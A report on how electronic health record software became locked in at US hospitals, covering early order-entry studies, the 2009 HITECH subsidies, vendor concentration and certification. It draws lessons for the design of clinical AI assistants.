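# What electronic health record lock-in predicts for the design of clinical AI assistants

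## What health record software, lock-in and clinical AI assistants are

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps its patients' charts, orders, test results, messages and billing data. US hospitals bought such software quickly after Congress voted in 2009 to subsidise it, and nearly all of them now run it. The best-known vendors, the companies that make and maintain it, are Epic and Oracle Health (formerly Cerner). Doctors and nurses objected to much of how the software worked, but most of what they objected to did not change. Economists call this lock-in, where changing an earlier choice costs more than it seems worth, even to people who would not make that choice again.

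Hospitals are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) assistants, mostly through the vendors of their health record software. This report examines which safety-relevant properties of these assistants are becoming as hard to change as the record software did, and which decisions about them are still open in December 2026. Safety-relevant properties are features that affect whether errors happen and whether anyone notices, traces or corrects them. The answers rely mainly on one historical case, which can show where to look for problems but cannot prove that they will occur.

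### What the record does in a working day

The Institute of Medicine's *Key Capabilities of an Electronic Health Record System* (2003) lists eight core functions, from storing patient data to public health reporting. A hospital physician uses most of them in a morning. She opens a patient's chart, which holds diagnoses, medications, allergies and earlier notes, and reads the overnight blood results. She orders an antibiotic from a list. The software fills in a default dose, checks the drug against the patient's allergies and other medicines, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The pharmacy, laboratory and radiology department receive their orders through links between their own systems and the record. Her inbox fills with results to acknowledge, questions from colleagues and messages that patients have sent through a web portal. She writes a note on each patient, and billing staff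 turn the notes into claims, so each note has to serve both the next clinician and the insurer. The federal government's *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits* lists insurance and billing information among the typical contents of a record, along with progress notes and vital signs.

The physician probably did not choose the record software. According to Bates and Ratwani (2023) in *Electronic Health Record Transitions*, the leaders of a hospital or hospital group usually pick a committee, which weighs usability and safety against price, clinical coverage and the ability to exchange data with other systems. The hospital pays for the software, but the price does not include the time its users lose to clumsy screens. *Active Involvement of End-Users in an EHR Procurement Process* therefore recommends involving clinicians in the purchase as best practice, and notes that some vendors do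 not include user-centred design in their development at all.

In small practices, the people who use the software may also pay for it, as the physicians did in the clinic that *Examining Electronic Medical Record Migration in a Team-Based Primary Care Clinic* describes. One of them said the cost had doubled when the vendor moved its customers to a hosted version, and the clinic changed vendors. This is only one clinic, but it suggests that lock-in is a matter of cost, and that people do leave when they use the product, pay for it themselves and can choose another.

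### How lock-in works

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine to keep its typebars from jamming, and how the arms maker Remington finished the layout after taking over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were perhaps 5,000 of these machines in the United States, and rivals were already building typewriters that didn't have the jamming problem, some with a more sensible keyboard. Then touch typing arrived, and from the start it was tied to Remington's layout. Rival makers could change their keys more easily than typists could change their habits, so between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of the other designs began to offer QWERTY.

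David draws three conditions from the story. The parts of the system depend on one another, since a typewriter is of little use without someone trained to use it. Each system gets cheaper to use as more people adopt it. And some of the investment, here the typists' skill, is nearly irreversible.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned the same process into a model. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose technology A or technology B for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies also become more valuable with every earlier buyer. Suppose *m* people have already bought A and *n* have bought B. To someone who prefers B, A is worth *a* + *sm* and B is worth *b* + *sn*, where *b* is larger than *a* and *s* is the value that each earlier buyer adds. This person gives up the preference and buys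 A once

*m* − *n* > (*b* − *a*) / *s*.

Likewise, buyers who prefer A switch to B once B's lead is large enough. While the lead stays between the two thresholds, everyone buys the product they prefer, and the lead wanders like a running tally of coin tosses. Eventually it crosses a threshold, and from then on everyone buys the same product. For example, if buyers who prefer B value it ten units more than A, and each earlier buyer of a product adds one unit to its value, then once A happens to lead by eleven buyers, everyone buys A.

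Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) presents the model and concludes that the winning technology may not be the efficient choice, that supply and demand do not reveal the winner in advance, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily dislodge it. The model also implies that a subsidy has far more effect while buyers are still choosing than after the market has settled on one technology, which matters for what Congress did in 2009.

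Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) dispute the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys*. They re-examined the typing experiments and the early competition between designs, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout. Klemperer (2004), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, leaves that dispute open but argues that it hardly affects the main point, because a better keyboard might have come along later and it is unclear what could have persuaded the first typists to wait for it. Lock-in therefore doesn't prove that a product is bad, and a claim that a particular feature of record software is harmful needs separate evidence.

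### What holds a hospital to its record system

Klemperer defines a switching cost as an investment specific to the current seller that a buyer would have to repeat with a new one, and this definition fits hospitals well. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of migration for a large health system at between hundreds of millions of dollars and more than $1 billion, including licences, consultants, redesigned work and data conversion. Lost productivity is an additional cost.

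A network effect exists when a product becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that hospitals are more than five times as likely to exchange patient data if they share a vendor. Common file formats have not removed this advantage. *Vendor of choice and the effectiveness of policies* reports that almost 30% of the hospitals whose software could produce the standard care summaries still said they could not exchange them with hospitals using another vendor's system.

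Learned skill creates lock-in much as it did for typists. Abulibdeh and colleagues state that more than 90% of US medical students and residents train on Epic, so a hospital that buys something else must retrain its new doctors. The last mechanism is everything the hospital has connected to the record. *Path Dependence* explains that a railway company is similarly reluctant to change its track gauge unless its neighbours change theirs too. A faulty connection in a hospital can be dangerous. Bates and Ratwani describe several institutions where, after a change of record software, hundreds of radiography orders or more were lost between systems and nobody acted on them.

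Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want much tighter regulation of Epic, also present the arguments in its defence. These are that no law requires hospitals to buy Epic, hospitals choose it after long evaluations, and every complex business system is expensive to leave. The arguments are fair, but they are compatible with lock-in, because a hospital can be content with its vendor overall and still be unable to get one bad screen changed.

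### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology-policy scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing. Early in a technology's life, people can change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, which was easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could foresee air pollution or leaded petrol.

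Collingridge thought better forecasting was a hopeless remedy. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small expense. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that flexibility costs money, and someone who can predict nothing about a technology cannot tell how much flexibility is worth buying. He answers this problem by arguing that ignorance comes in degrees. People in 1990 could foresee the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the car, because they had already lived with cars.

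Clinical AI assistants are closer to the electric car, in that they are new but arrive in hospitals that have used record software for well over a decade, often inside that software. If Croy is right, that experience should give some idea of which kinds of flexibility are worth paying for.

### Five layers

"The record system" is too coarse a unit for this purpose, because its parts harden at different speeds.

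| Layer | What it settles | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Whose software the hospital runs | Hospital leadership, by replacing the system |
| Data structure | How the software codes and stores each fact | Mostly the vendor |
| Screen design | What clinicians see, in what order, after how many clicks | Mostly the vendor |
| Configuration | Alerts, templates, default doses and other local settings | The hospital, within limits that the vendor sets |
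| Contract or regulation | What the parties owe each other and what the law requires | Both parties at renewal; legislators and agencies |

Changing the vendor is the slowest and most expensive of these moves. Bates and Ratwani advise hospitals to schedule the start of a new system at least a year after choosing it. Even then, data structure causes trouble. Laboratory results and notes transfer fairly easily, but medications do not, because the old system codes how and when to take each drug too loosely. A primary care physician may need 20 or 30 minutes to redo the prescriptions of one complex patient. The obstacle to changing screen design is users' habits. A vendor could redraw a screen in its next release, but every user would then have to relearn it.

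Configuration should be easy to change, because a hospital can revisit any of its tens of thousands of configuration decisions without leaving its vendor. Errors in these decisions reach patients directly. Bates and Ratwani report that someone at one institution had inadvertently set the default dose of an important opioid too high, and clinicians tend to assume that a suggested dose suits the patient in front of them. Corrections can still be slow. Bates and Ratwani also report that one of them had the wrong practice location in the system, had to fix it by hand for every patient, and waited nine months for a repair.

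The layers also affect one another. Brunner, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Local Control" to "Dependency"*, interviewed 42 staff members at four US health systems that had replaced home-built or mixed software with a single product from Epic or Cerner. Staff who used to make changes themselves now had to ask the vendor. One interviewee described being told to wait three months; another said that the hospital and vendor blamed each other while physicians could not enter orders. These cases show that a decision about the vendor can make the configuration layer harder to change, though four sites are too few to show how common this is.

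Contracts and rules can make the other layers hard to change. Some vendors charge large penalties if a hospital postpones its starting date. Record software must pass federal certification for its users to qualify for certain Medicare programmes, and the certification requirements bind vendors and hospitals until an agency changes them.

### Clinical AI assistants

A clinical AI assistant is software built on a language model (a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it) that writes, summarises, answers questions or proposes actions for a clinician during care. Older alerts follow rules that someone can look up and edit. A language model composes each output afresh, which matters for safety because there is no single rule to correct when a sentence is wrong.

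An ambient scribe listens to a visit and drafts the note, which the physician reads, edits and signs. If a patient mentions, while talking about her knee, that she has stopped taking ibuprofen because it upset her stomach, the scribe should record that she stopped and why. If the draft lists ibuprofen as a current medicine and the physician misses it, the error enters the chart under the physician's name.

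A chart summary condenses what is already in a patient's record. A doctor admitting a man with heart failure may face ten years of notes, which the assistant reduces to half a page. Omissions are hard to catch, because finding one requires reading the notes that the summary was supposed to replace.

Clinical AI assistants can draft replies to patients' messages in the clinician's inbox. For example, if a patient asks whether he should take his blood pressure tablet before a fasting blood test, the assistant drafts an answer, and a nurse or physician sends, rewrites or deletes it.

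An agent that queues orders goes a step further. After a visit in which the physician raised the dose of a diuretic, it might prepare the new prescription and a potassium test for two weeks later, then leave both for her to sign. If the agent made a mistake in either order, she could approve it with one click.

Yuksel (2025) documents a clinical question-answering assistant inside the Epic record of a European university hospital. When a clinician asks a question, the system retrieves relevant passages from the patient's data, the hospital's own documents and the medical literature, and the model writes an answer from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. In practice the categories overlap, and summaries, information retrieval and note drafting together made up more than 70% of the use in a one-month pilot with 28 physicians.

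The hospital ran the model, Qwen3-235B, on its own premises, so in principle it could replace the model and keep Epic. A hospital that uses whatever model its record vendor supplies gives up that option. This hospital later opened the assistant to all staff, and about a thousand people used it over five months. They sent in less feedback than the pilot group had, and Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring alongside voluntary reports. Collingridge's remedy depends on finding mistakes quickly and easily, but voluntary reports, the easiest way to find them here, began to decline within months.

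## Up to 2008: early warnings, and a hospital that switched its system off

In 2008 most US hospitals still had no electronic record to be locked into. Jha, DesRoches and colleagues surveyed them that year and found that 1.5% had a comprehensive record in all clinical units and another 7.6% had a basic one in at least one unit (*Use of Electronic Health Records in U.S. Hospitals*, 2009). Doctors ordered drugs by computer in 17% of hospitals.

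Ordering software attracted most of the early research because it promised to improve safety. Ozdas and Miller (2007), in *Care Provider Order Entry (CPOE)*, trace its first lasting success in the United States to El Camino Hospital in California in the early 1970s. Interest grew after 1999, when the Institute of Medicine estimated that avoidable errors killed up to 98,000 hospital patients a year. Large employers then formed the Leapfrog Group to steer their staff towards hospitals that met its safety standards, which included computerised ordering.

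Few hospitals met that standard. Many physicians resisted the technology, and some hospitals said it was too expensive without subsidies. California Healthline's *Few Hospitals Installing Computerized Order Entry Systems* cites a 2003 estimate of $7.9 million to install a system in an average-sized hospital and $1.34 million a year to run it. None of the hospitals in that study expected the system to pay for itself.

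### Fewer errors, but not clearly fewer injuries

The most influential evidence in favour of computerized order entry came from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which had written its own software. Berger and Kichak (2004), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reexamined the two main Brigham studies, separating errors from injuries. In the first study, serious medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55%, but actual injuries fell by only 17%, which could have been chance. The second study compared four periods between 1992 and 1997 and counted 5 preventable injuries before the software, 15 in the first period after its introduction, and 2 in each of the last two.

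Those counts are too small to prove that the software first harmed patients and then protected them, and Berger and Kichak went too far when they extrapolated them to a national cost of $6 billion a year. A second finding from Brigham, that life-threatening near misses rose after the software arrived, is firmer. The researchers traced the rise to faults in how the software handled orders for potassium infusions, and the problem disappeared once the hospital refined it.

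### Cedars-Sinai

Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, the largest private hospital in the western United States, also wrote its own ordering software, Patient Care Expert. It started the system in October 2002 and shut it down three months later. The fullest account is a Washington Post story by Ceci Connolly from March 2005, which NBC News carried as *Cedars-Sinai doctors cling to pen and paper*. About 2,000 doctors could treat patients at the hospital, but only a fraction of them had helped develop the software. Training was insufficient, and administrators introduced the system across the whole hospital at once instead of ward by ward.

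Many doctors complained that the system took too much time. The lung specialist Andrew Wachtel said that a task that once took him three minutes of shorthand at the bedside now took 30 to 40 minutes. Some colleagues doubted such figures, and one went round with a stopwatch to show that they were exaggerated. The software also rejected slightly misspelled drug names and had no way to order a gradual return to solid food, a routine instruction.

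Doctors complained most about the alerts. Stephen Uman, an infectious disease specialist, ordered 1 gram of the antibiotic vancomycin for a patient. He had rounded up from the recommended 928 milligrams because pharmacies supply the drug in multiples of 250 milligrams, but the software rejected the order. Doctors also described incidents that had affected patients. According to Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003), a patient with heart failure went without his pills until he mentioned it to a nurse, and a baby received the anaesthetic for a circumcision a day early.

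Administrators accepted that ordering was too slow but denied that the software endangered patients, and they had some evidence for that denial. Doctors withdrew 35% of the orders that set off an alert, which suggests that the alerts caught real mistakes, although the figure would also include legitimate orders that doctors gave up on. For 20 years, one physician had prescribed ten times the correct dose of a drug while nurses silently corrected it, and the mistake came to light only when the software flagged his order. Nurses were also glad to stop deciphering handwriting.

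Pressure from doctors forced the hospital's management to suspend the system. An Associated Press report, copied in DocNotes' *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center suspends CPOE* (2003), describes a staff meeting at which more than 400 physicians confronted administrators and voted almost unanimously to urge a halt until the problems were fixed. The suspension followed within days. The hospital's computing department then tried to plan what to do next, and a subcommittee looked at other products without choosing one. A year after the suspension, the board put computerised ordering on hold until at least 2006, according to California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006*.

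Several circumstances probably made withdrawal possible, though no study has tested them. The staff had used the software for only three months, so everyone still knew how to work on paper. The hospital had written it and had no vendor contract to break. Without electronic ordering, doctors could still read laboratory results and X-rays on screen, because the other systems did not depend on it. No federal payment depended on it either. Many of the objectors ran private practices and were not hospital employees. Connolly notes that full-time staff physicians were more receptive to the software, and doctors who bring their own patients to a hospital are harder to overrule.

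Withdrawal was still expensive. Estimates of what the hospital had spent reached $34 million, which officials said was too high without giving another figure. Cedars-Sinai also lost whatever protection the alerts had given and paid extra layers of staff to check orders two or three times. It was an extreme case, but David Brailer, then the federal coordinator for health information technology, told Connolly that up to 30% of such projects failed.

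### Twenty-two ways to get an order wrong

The Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania used its ordering software from 1997 to 2004. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues studied it during the last two years for *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005). They interviewed and shadowed doctors, nurses and pharmacists, ran five focus groups, and then surveyed 261 junior doctors, almost nine in ten of those who regularly ordered drugs. They identified 22 types of medication error that the software made easier. Ten came from information scattered across separate systems, and twelve from a mismatch between the software's rules and the way people worked.

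For example, the screen for choosing a dose listed the units that the pharmacy stocked, so a drug that patients normally took in doses of 20 or 30 milligrams might appear as 10. Some junior doctors read this as the usual dose, and 73% of those surveyed had used the screen within three months to find a low dose for an unfamiliar drug. A doctor might need 20 screens to see all of one patient's medicines, and the patient's name did not appear on every screen. More than half of the doctors reported trouble telling which patient they were ordering for. Antibiotics lapsed after about three days unless a doctor renewed them, but the reminder was a sticker on the paper chart, and doctors who ordered on the computer seldom saw it. In the survey, 83% had noticed an unintended gap in treatment.

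These figures describe risks that doctors remembered. Koppel and colleagues did not count injuries or compare the software with paper. Pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. According to the abstract, three quarters of the doctors had seen each type of risk, but the survey covered only some of the 22 types, and the share of doctors who had seen each one ranged from about half to more than nine in ten.

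Critics replied quickly. Chin (2005), in *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds*, reports that the vendor, Eclipsys, called the product a first-generation system it no longer sold. The hospital had replaced it in 2004 with Eclipsys's newer system. David Bates, whose team had run the Brigham studies, objected that nobody had measured whether errors rose or fell overall. Koppel agreed that newer systems had fixed many of the faults but said they had introduced others.

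The product's age is also relevant to lock-in. Its design dated from the late 1960s, it had once held as much as 60% of the market, and many hospitals were still using it years after Eclipsys stopped selling it. Koppel and colleagues thought many of the faults were easy to correct, but Eclipsys's fix for many of them was a different product, so a hospital had to replace its software to get better screens.

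The complaints also came from different groups at the two hospitals. At Cedars-Sinai, established physicians ended a system in three months. At Pennsylvania, the main users were junior doctors in training, and Koppel and colleagues list their low status as one reason problems stayed hidden. Two hospitals are too few to settle the point, but they suggest that software lasts longer when the people it hinders have little power to refuse it.

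### Pittsburgh and Seattle

The most alarming early result came from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which installed a Cerner ordering system across the whole hospital over six days in October 2002. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) covers 1,942 children transferred there from other hospitals for specialised care. In the 13 months before installation, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.57%), compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. After adjustment for other factors that affect mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

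A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the deaths, as Han and colleagues acknowledged. The period after installation was short and fell in autumn and winter, although a comparison of matching five-month periods gave the same association. The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) describes changes in the hospital's work that could plausibly explain the association. Staff could no longer enter orders while a child was on the way, because the software did not yet list the child as a patient. Ready-made groups of orders for common emergencies did not work properly, a nurse had to activate each order, and the pharmacy had to process it before releasing the drug. Doctors and nurses spent more time away from the bedside, and the computer sometimes froze.

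Another team at the same hospital had found fewer injuries from drugs after installation. Both findings can be true, since software that prevents wrong doses can also delay correct ones.

Seattle's children's hospital installed the same vendor's product about a year later. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared deaths in its intensive care unit over the 13 months before and after. Mortality fell from 4.22% to 3.46% among all 2,533 patients, and from 9.6% to 6.29% among the 284 transferred from elsewhere. Neither change was statistically significant. The transferred group can have included only about twenty deaths, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction, but the figures show no increase like Pittsburgh's.

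Seattle installed its system after Pittsburgh, and its leaders first worked with Pittsburgh's to find out what had gone wrong. Del Beccaro and colleagues describe how Seattle's leaders prepared standard order sets, kept a way to obtain emergency drugs outside the software, and insisted that doctors and nurses keep talking face to face.

The two studies show that buying this product did not by itself determine the result. Christopher Longhurst of Stanford's children's hospital, which started Cerner's ordering software in 2007 and later reported a 20% fall in mortality, goes further. In Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), he says the software is not what counts, "it's how you implement it". But the studies do not show that the product's design was harmless, because Seattle's precautions were partly ways around it, and Stanford had customised it heavily.

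The studies also measured different groups. Han and colleagues counted all transferred children and Del Beccaro and colleagues only those in intensive care, which may explain why Seattle's baseline death rate was so much higher. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) collected comments from seven specialists, who judged the two studies "almost non-comparable" and thought the organisation often mattered more than the technology. Speed is probably the best single explanation for why some results were good and others bad. Ohio State University's *Patients benefit when doctor uses computer, not paper, to write prescriptions* reports that computerised ordering there cut the time from prescription to drug by 64%, whereas in Pittsburgh it appears to have lengthened the wait for the sickest children.

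### The note that Medicare paid for

Ordering software was largely left to hospitals and vendors, but the federal government had already shaped the clinical note. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays physicians more for more complex visits. In 1995 the agency that ran Medicare issued guidelines on what a note must contain to justify each level of payment, and in 1997 it issued a second version that physicians could follow instead.

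Both versions relied heavily on counting. An extended account of the present illness needed at least four of eight listed elements, such as location, severity and duration. A complete review of symptoms covered at least ten of fourteen body systems. The 1997 version required at least two listed findings in each of nine areas for a comprehensive general examination. For a new patient, the history, the examination and the medical decision each had to reach the level the doctor billed. A doctor who thought hard about a difficult case but documented only seven body systems could therefore bill only for a simpler visit.

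These rules applied to paper records as well. But software that counts body systems is much easier to write than software that judges whether a note will help the next doctor, and hospitals had a financial reason to want the counting. The result was templates that listed the required items, often with normal findings already filled in. Doctors could use them to meet the billing rule quickly, but the resulting note could record an examination nobody had performed. The counting rules for office visits lasted until 2021, by which time nearly every hospital had software built around them.

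### Who could change what in 2008

Hospital boards had the most freedom. Most had not chosen a vendor, though some large organisations had, such as Kaiser Permanente, which had picked Epic. A board could wait, buy, build or go back to paper. The highest estimate of what Cedars-Sinai spent on its abandoned software, $34 million, is disputed, but even that is far less than a large health system now pays to change vendors.

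A hospital that already had software could still change order sets, alerts and default doses, which mainly took staff time. Ozdas and Miller estimated that a careful team could design 80% to 90% of an ordering system correctly in advance and had to learn the rest by watching people use it. They also observed that many vendors cut back their support just after a system went into use, when hospitals needed it most. Vendors could also redesign screens while relatively few clinicians had learned the old ones.

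The federal government could have rewritten the documentation guidelines before most hospitals bought software to satisfy them. It could also have required vendors to test their products for the faults Koppel and colleagues had listed. In 2004 the New York Times put the cost of equipping every hospital by the end of the decade at $20 billion or more, and noted that nobody had proposed spending it. Whoever provided the money would be able to set conditions on what hospitals bought.

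## 2009 to 2015: subsidies, deadlines and the choice of vendor

In February 2009, Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act as part of an economic stimulus package. The act offered money, with conditions attached, for adopting electronic health records. Abulibdeh and colleagues put the allocation at $27 billion, and the government eventually paid out more than $30 billion.

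### How the subsidy worked

To receive a subsidy, a hospital or physician had to show "meaningful use" of a certified product, not just buy it. *"Meaningful use" of electronic health records and its relevance to laboratories and pathologists* lists the Act's three requirements: using the software in a meaningful way, such as to send prescriptions, using it to exchange health information, and using it to submit quality measures. Two federal agencies worked out the details. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which run the public insurance programmes, paid the subsidies, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) oversaw certification.

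First, a vendor declared that its product met the government's criteria and submitted it to an approved testing body. A hospital then bought the certified product, installed it and attested that its staff were meeting a list of objectives. Medicare, or the state's Medicaid programme for people on low incomes, then paid the hospital. From 2015, hospitals that had not complied lost part of their Medicare payments.

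The objectives were meant to become harder in stages. According to *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records*, the Stage 1 rules took effect in September 2010 and contained 15 core objectives and a menu of 10 others, mostly about capturing and sharing patient data. Stage 2 put more weight on coordinating care, and regulators delayed it until 2014. *Payment Reform* describes a third stage, expected in 2016, that was supposed to show that care had improved.

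The programme got software into hospitals. *Characteristics of Patient Portals Developed in the Context of Health Information Exchanges* reports that 4% of surveyed hospitals met the Stage 1 criteria in 2010 and 42% in 2012. By 2015, 83.8% of hospitals had electronic records, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*, up from fewer than one in ten in 2008. Most American hospitals therefore chose their software within a few years of one another, from the products then on sale.

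### Vendors who could install on time

Hospitals with a deadline needed to know that the installation would finish, and Epic could offer better evidence of this than most vendors. In 2003 Kaiser Permanente, a health system with 8.4 million patients, had chosen Epic for a $1.8 billion installation, a contract that Abulibdeh and colleagues treat as the company's breakthrough. Epic's own staff ran the installations, and it sold a single integrated product while its competitors grew by buying other companies. After 2009, hospital executives who were nervous about such a large project could ask Epic's existing customers how theirs had gone.

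Batt and Appelbaum (2025), in *Financialization through Health IT, Part I*, argue that the "rush to adopt" favoured established vendors, and that new companies received no comparable federal subsidies. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that certification was so undemanding that weak products passed it, and that hospitals that had bought them later moved to stronger vendors.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index measures how far a few sellers dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, so ten equal sellers score 1,000, four score 2,500 and a monopolist scores 10,000. For record software the shares are often shares of hospital beds, which gives large hospitals more weight. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that the national index rose from 1,452 in 2012 to over 2,500 by 2018, the level at which US regulators then called a market highly concentrated. Over the same years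 Epic's share of acute care beds rose from 20.6% to 46.5%. Counted by beds, Epic contributed about 420 points in 2012 and about 2,160 in 2018, so its growth accounts for most or all of the rise.

In 2012, when two in five hospitals had already met Stage 1, the market was still fragmented. Epic's share of hospitals, as opposed to beds, grew from 28% in 2018 to 42% in 2024, according to Kaufman Hall's *Epic increases lead in EHR market*. Almost all hospitals already had software by 2018, so much of the concentration must have come from hospitals replacing one vendor with another. The subsidy explains why hospitals bought when they did, but only part of why so many ended up with the same company.

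Mergers explain another part. When hospitals merge, their executives tend to move everyone to one record system. The American Medical Association (AMA (2026)) found that hospital ownership became more concentrated, with the average local score on the same index rising from 3,722 in 2013 to 4,205 in 2024.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* reports the latest figures from KLAS, a research firm that interviews buyers of health care software. In 2025, Epic had 43.7% of acute care hospitals and 56.9% of beds, Oracle Health had 21.9% of hospitals and MEDITECH had 14.7%. KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* reports that purchase decisions covered 164 hospitals in 2025, down from 272 in 2024. Only two groups with more than ten hospitals made an enterprise-wide choice, and both chose Epic. KLAS attributes the slowdown to uncertainty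 about government policy and to competing investments, including AI. Oracle Health did not give KLAS a list of its new contracts, so its gains may be slightly understated.

### Why a hospital buys what its neighbours have

Buyers give data exchange with nearby hospitals as one of their reasons for choosing Epic, and records do match better between sites that share a vendor. *Quantitating and assessing interoperability between electronic health records* compared records from 68 cancer treatment sites that used five vendors' products. It scored how well data on six drugs and six laboratory tests, all of which already had well-accepted standards, matched from one site to another, with 1 as a perfect score. Pairs of sites averaged 0.68 if they shared a vendor and 0.22 if they did not. As Jercich points out in *Even using the same EHR vendor doesn't guarantee interoperability*, even at 0.68 a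 receiving site would understand only about two thirds of the data types. Data without agreed standards probably match less well.

Whether two hospitals use the same vendor affects their patients. Dix, Moran and Nguyen (2024), in *Costs of Technological Frictions*, used Medicare claims from 2005 to 2019 to compare pairs of hospitals before and after a software change put both on the same vendor. Charges for patients transferred between the two fell by about 4%, and hospital admissions within 60 days fell by about 11% among patients referred from one to the other. The hospitals also sent each other 8% more transfers and 9% to 10% more referrals. Hospitals choose when to change vendors, so something else that changed at the same time could explain these results. This explanation is less likely because the flow of patients did not change when a hospital switched vendors without ending up on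 the same one as its partner.

The hospital results suggest that earlier buyers' influence is mostly local, whereas in Arthur's model every earlier buyer counts equally. If every other hospital in a city runs Epic, a hospital that runs something else loses referrals, whatever the national market looks like. Health Data Management's *Hospitals using the same EHR developer more likely to share patients* describes a study of 3,076 hospitals between 2011 and 2016, which similarly found that the more a vendor dominated a market, the more its dominance affected both which system a hospital chose and where its patients went.

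### What a certificate proved

Certification was the government's one chance to examine the software before paying for it, and testing bodies reviewed each product before any hospital installed it. The rules also called for later testing in real use, but according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, those evaluations "were never effective".

The rules addressed usability by requiring vendors to follow a user-centred design process for eight safety-related functions, including order entry, allergy and interaction checks and medication lists, and to report how they had tested them. Raj Ratwani and other researchers at MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Washington area, examined 50 of the largest vendors, whose certified products accounted for 90% of meaningful-use attestations between April 2013 and November 2014. McCann's *Many ONC-certified EHRs actually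 fail to meet certification standards* summarises their 2015 findings. More than a third of the vendors had not provided the required description of their design process. Some 63% had tested with fewer than the recommended 15 users, and 17% had included no physicians in tests of software meant for physicians.

Ratwani's team thought that poor testing might be a major cause of poor usability. That is plausible, but the study examined vendors' reports and did not measure anyone using the software. A vendor could recruit thirty physicians for its tests, write an impeccable report and still release software that is hard to use.

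The American Medical Association and MedStar then used the same kind of certification data to rate the design and testing processes of 20 common products on a 15-point scale. Three got full marks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA, MedStar framework aims to improve EHR usability*, including the hospital systems Sunrise, from Allscripts, and Paragon, from McKesson. Both now belong to Altera Digital Health, which had 2.9% of acute care hospitals in 2025 and won one new hospital customer that year. A good testing process evidently did not decide which products survived, though two cases are too few to tell what did.

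The government's case against eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, shows how a company could allegedly obtain a certificate without meeting the requirements. In 2017 the company and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle allegations that it had obtained its certificate by deception. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* alleges that the software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but the company typed in only the 16 codes used in the certification test. Prosecutors also alleged that the product did not reliably record some imaging orders, did not always check for drug interactions, and did not meet the requirement that customers be able to move their data to another vendor. The settlement involved no finding of liability.

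The allegation about data transfer matters for lock-in because customers who believed the certificate would have thought switching vendors was easier than it was. Under the settlement, eClinicalWorks had to tell customers promptly about safety problems and offer to transfer their data to another vendor for free. These terms are sensible, but they bound only one company for five years, after a software technician had sued on the government's behalf. The government could have made them conditions of certification for every vendor in 2010.

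### What clinicians asked for, and what they got

The American Medical Association commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out what made physicians satisfied or dissatisfied with their work. For *Factors Affecting Physician Professional Satisfaction and Their Implications for Patient Care*, Friedberg, Chen and colleagues (2014) visited 30 practices in six states between January and August 2013, interviewed 220 people and sent a survey to 656 physicians, of whom 447 replied. The practices were varied but were not a national sample.

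Physicians' experience with record software was one of the two most important new findings. They described slow data entry, screens that pulled their attention away from the patient, products that could not exchange information, and notes so full of template text that they were less useful. They also resented documenting things twice to satisfy the meaningful-use rules. Yet only one in five wanted to return to paper, and nearly all of those interviewed saw benefits, such as reading a chart from home. Friedberg and colleagues nonetheless remarked that physicians "cannot buy, install, and use a promise", and recommended making better usability a precondition of certification.

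In spring 2014 the AMA wrote to Karen DeSalvo, the National Coordinator, asking that the certification process be "substantially overhauled", according to the AMA's news page. That September it published eight priorities for usability, which The Health Care Blog (2014) lists in full. Some were fairly concrete, such as letting users give feedback on a product after installation and making products modular. Others, such as reducing cognitive workload, would have needed much more work before any testing body could check them. Steven Stack, the AMA's president-elect, told The Hospitalist that more flexible meaningful-use rules would be the most helpful first step.

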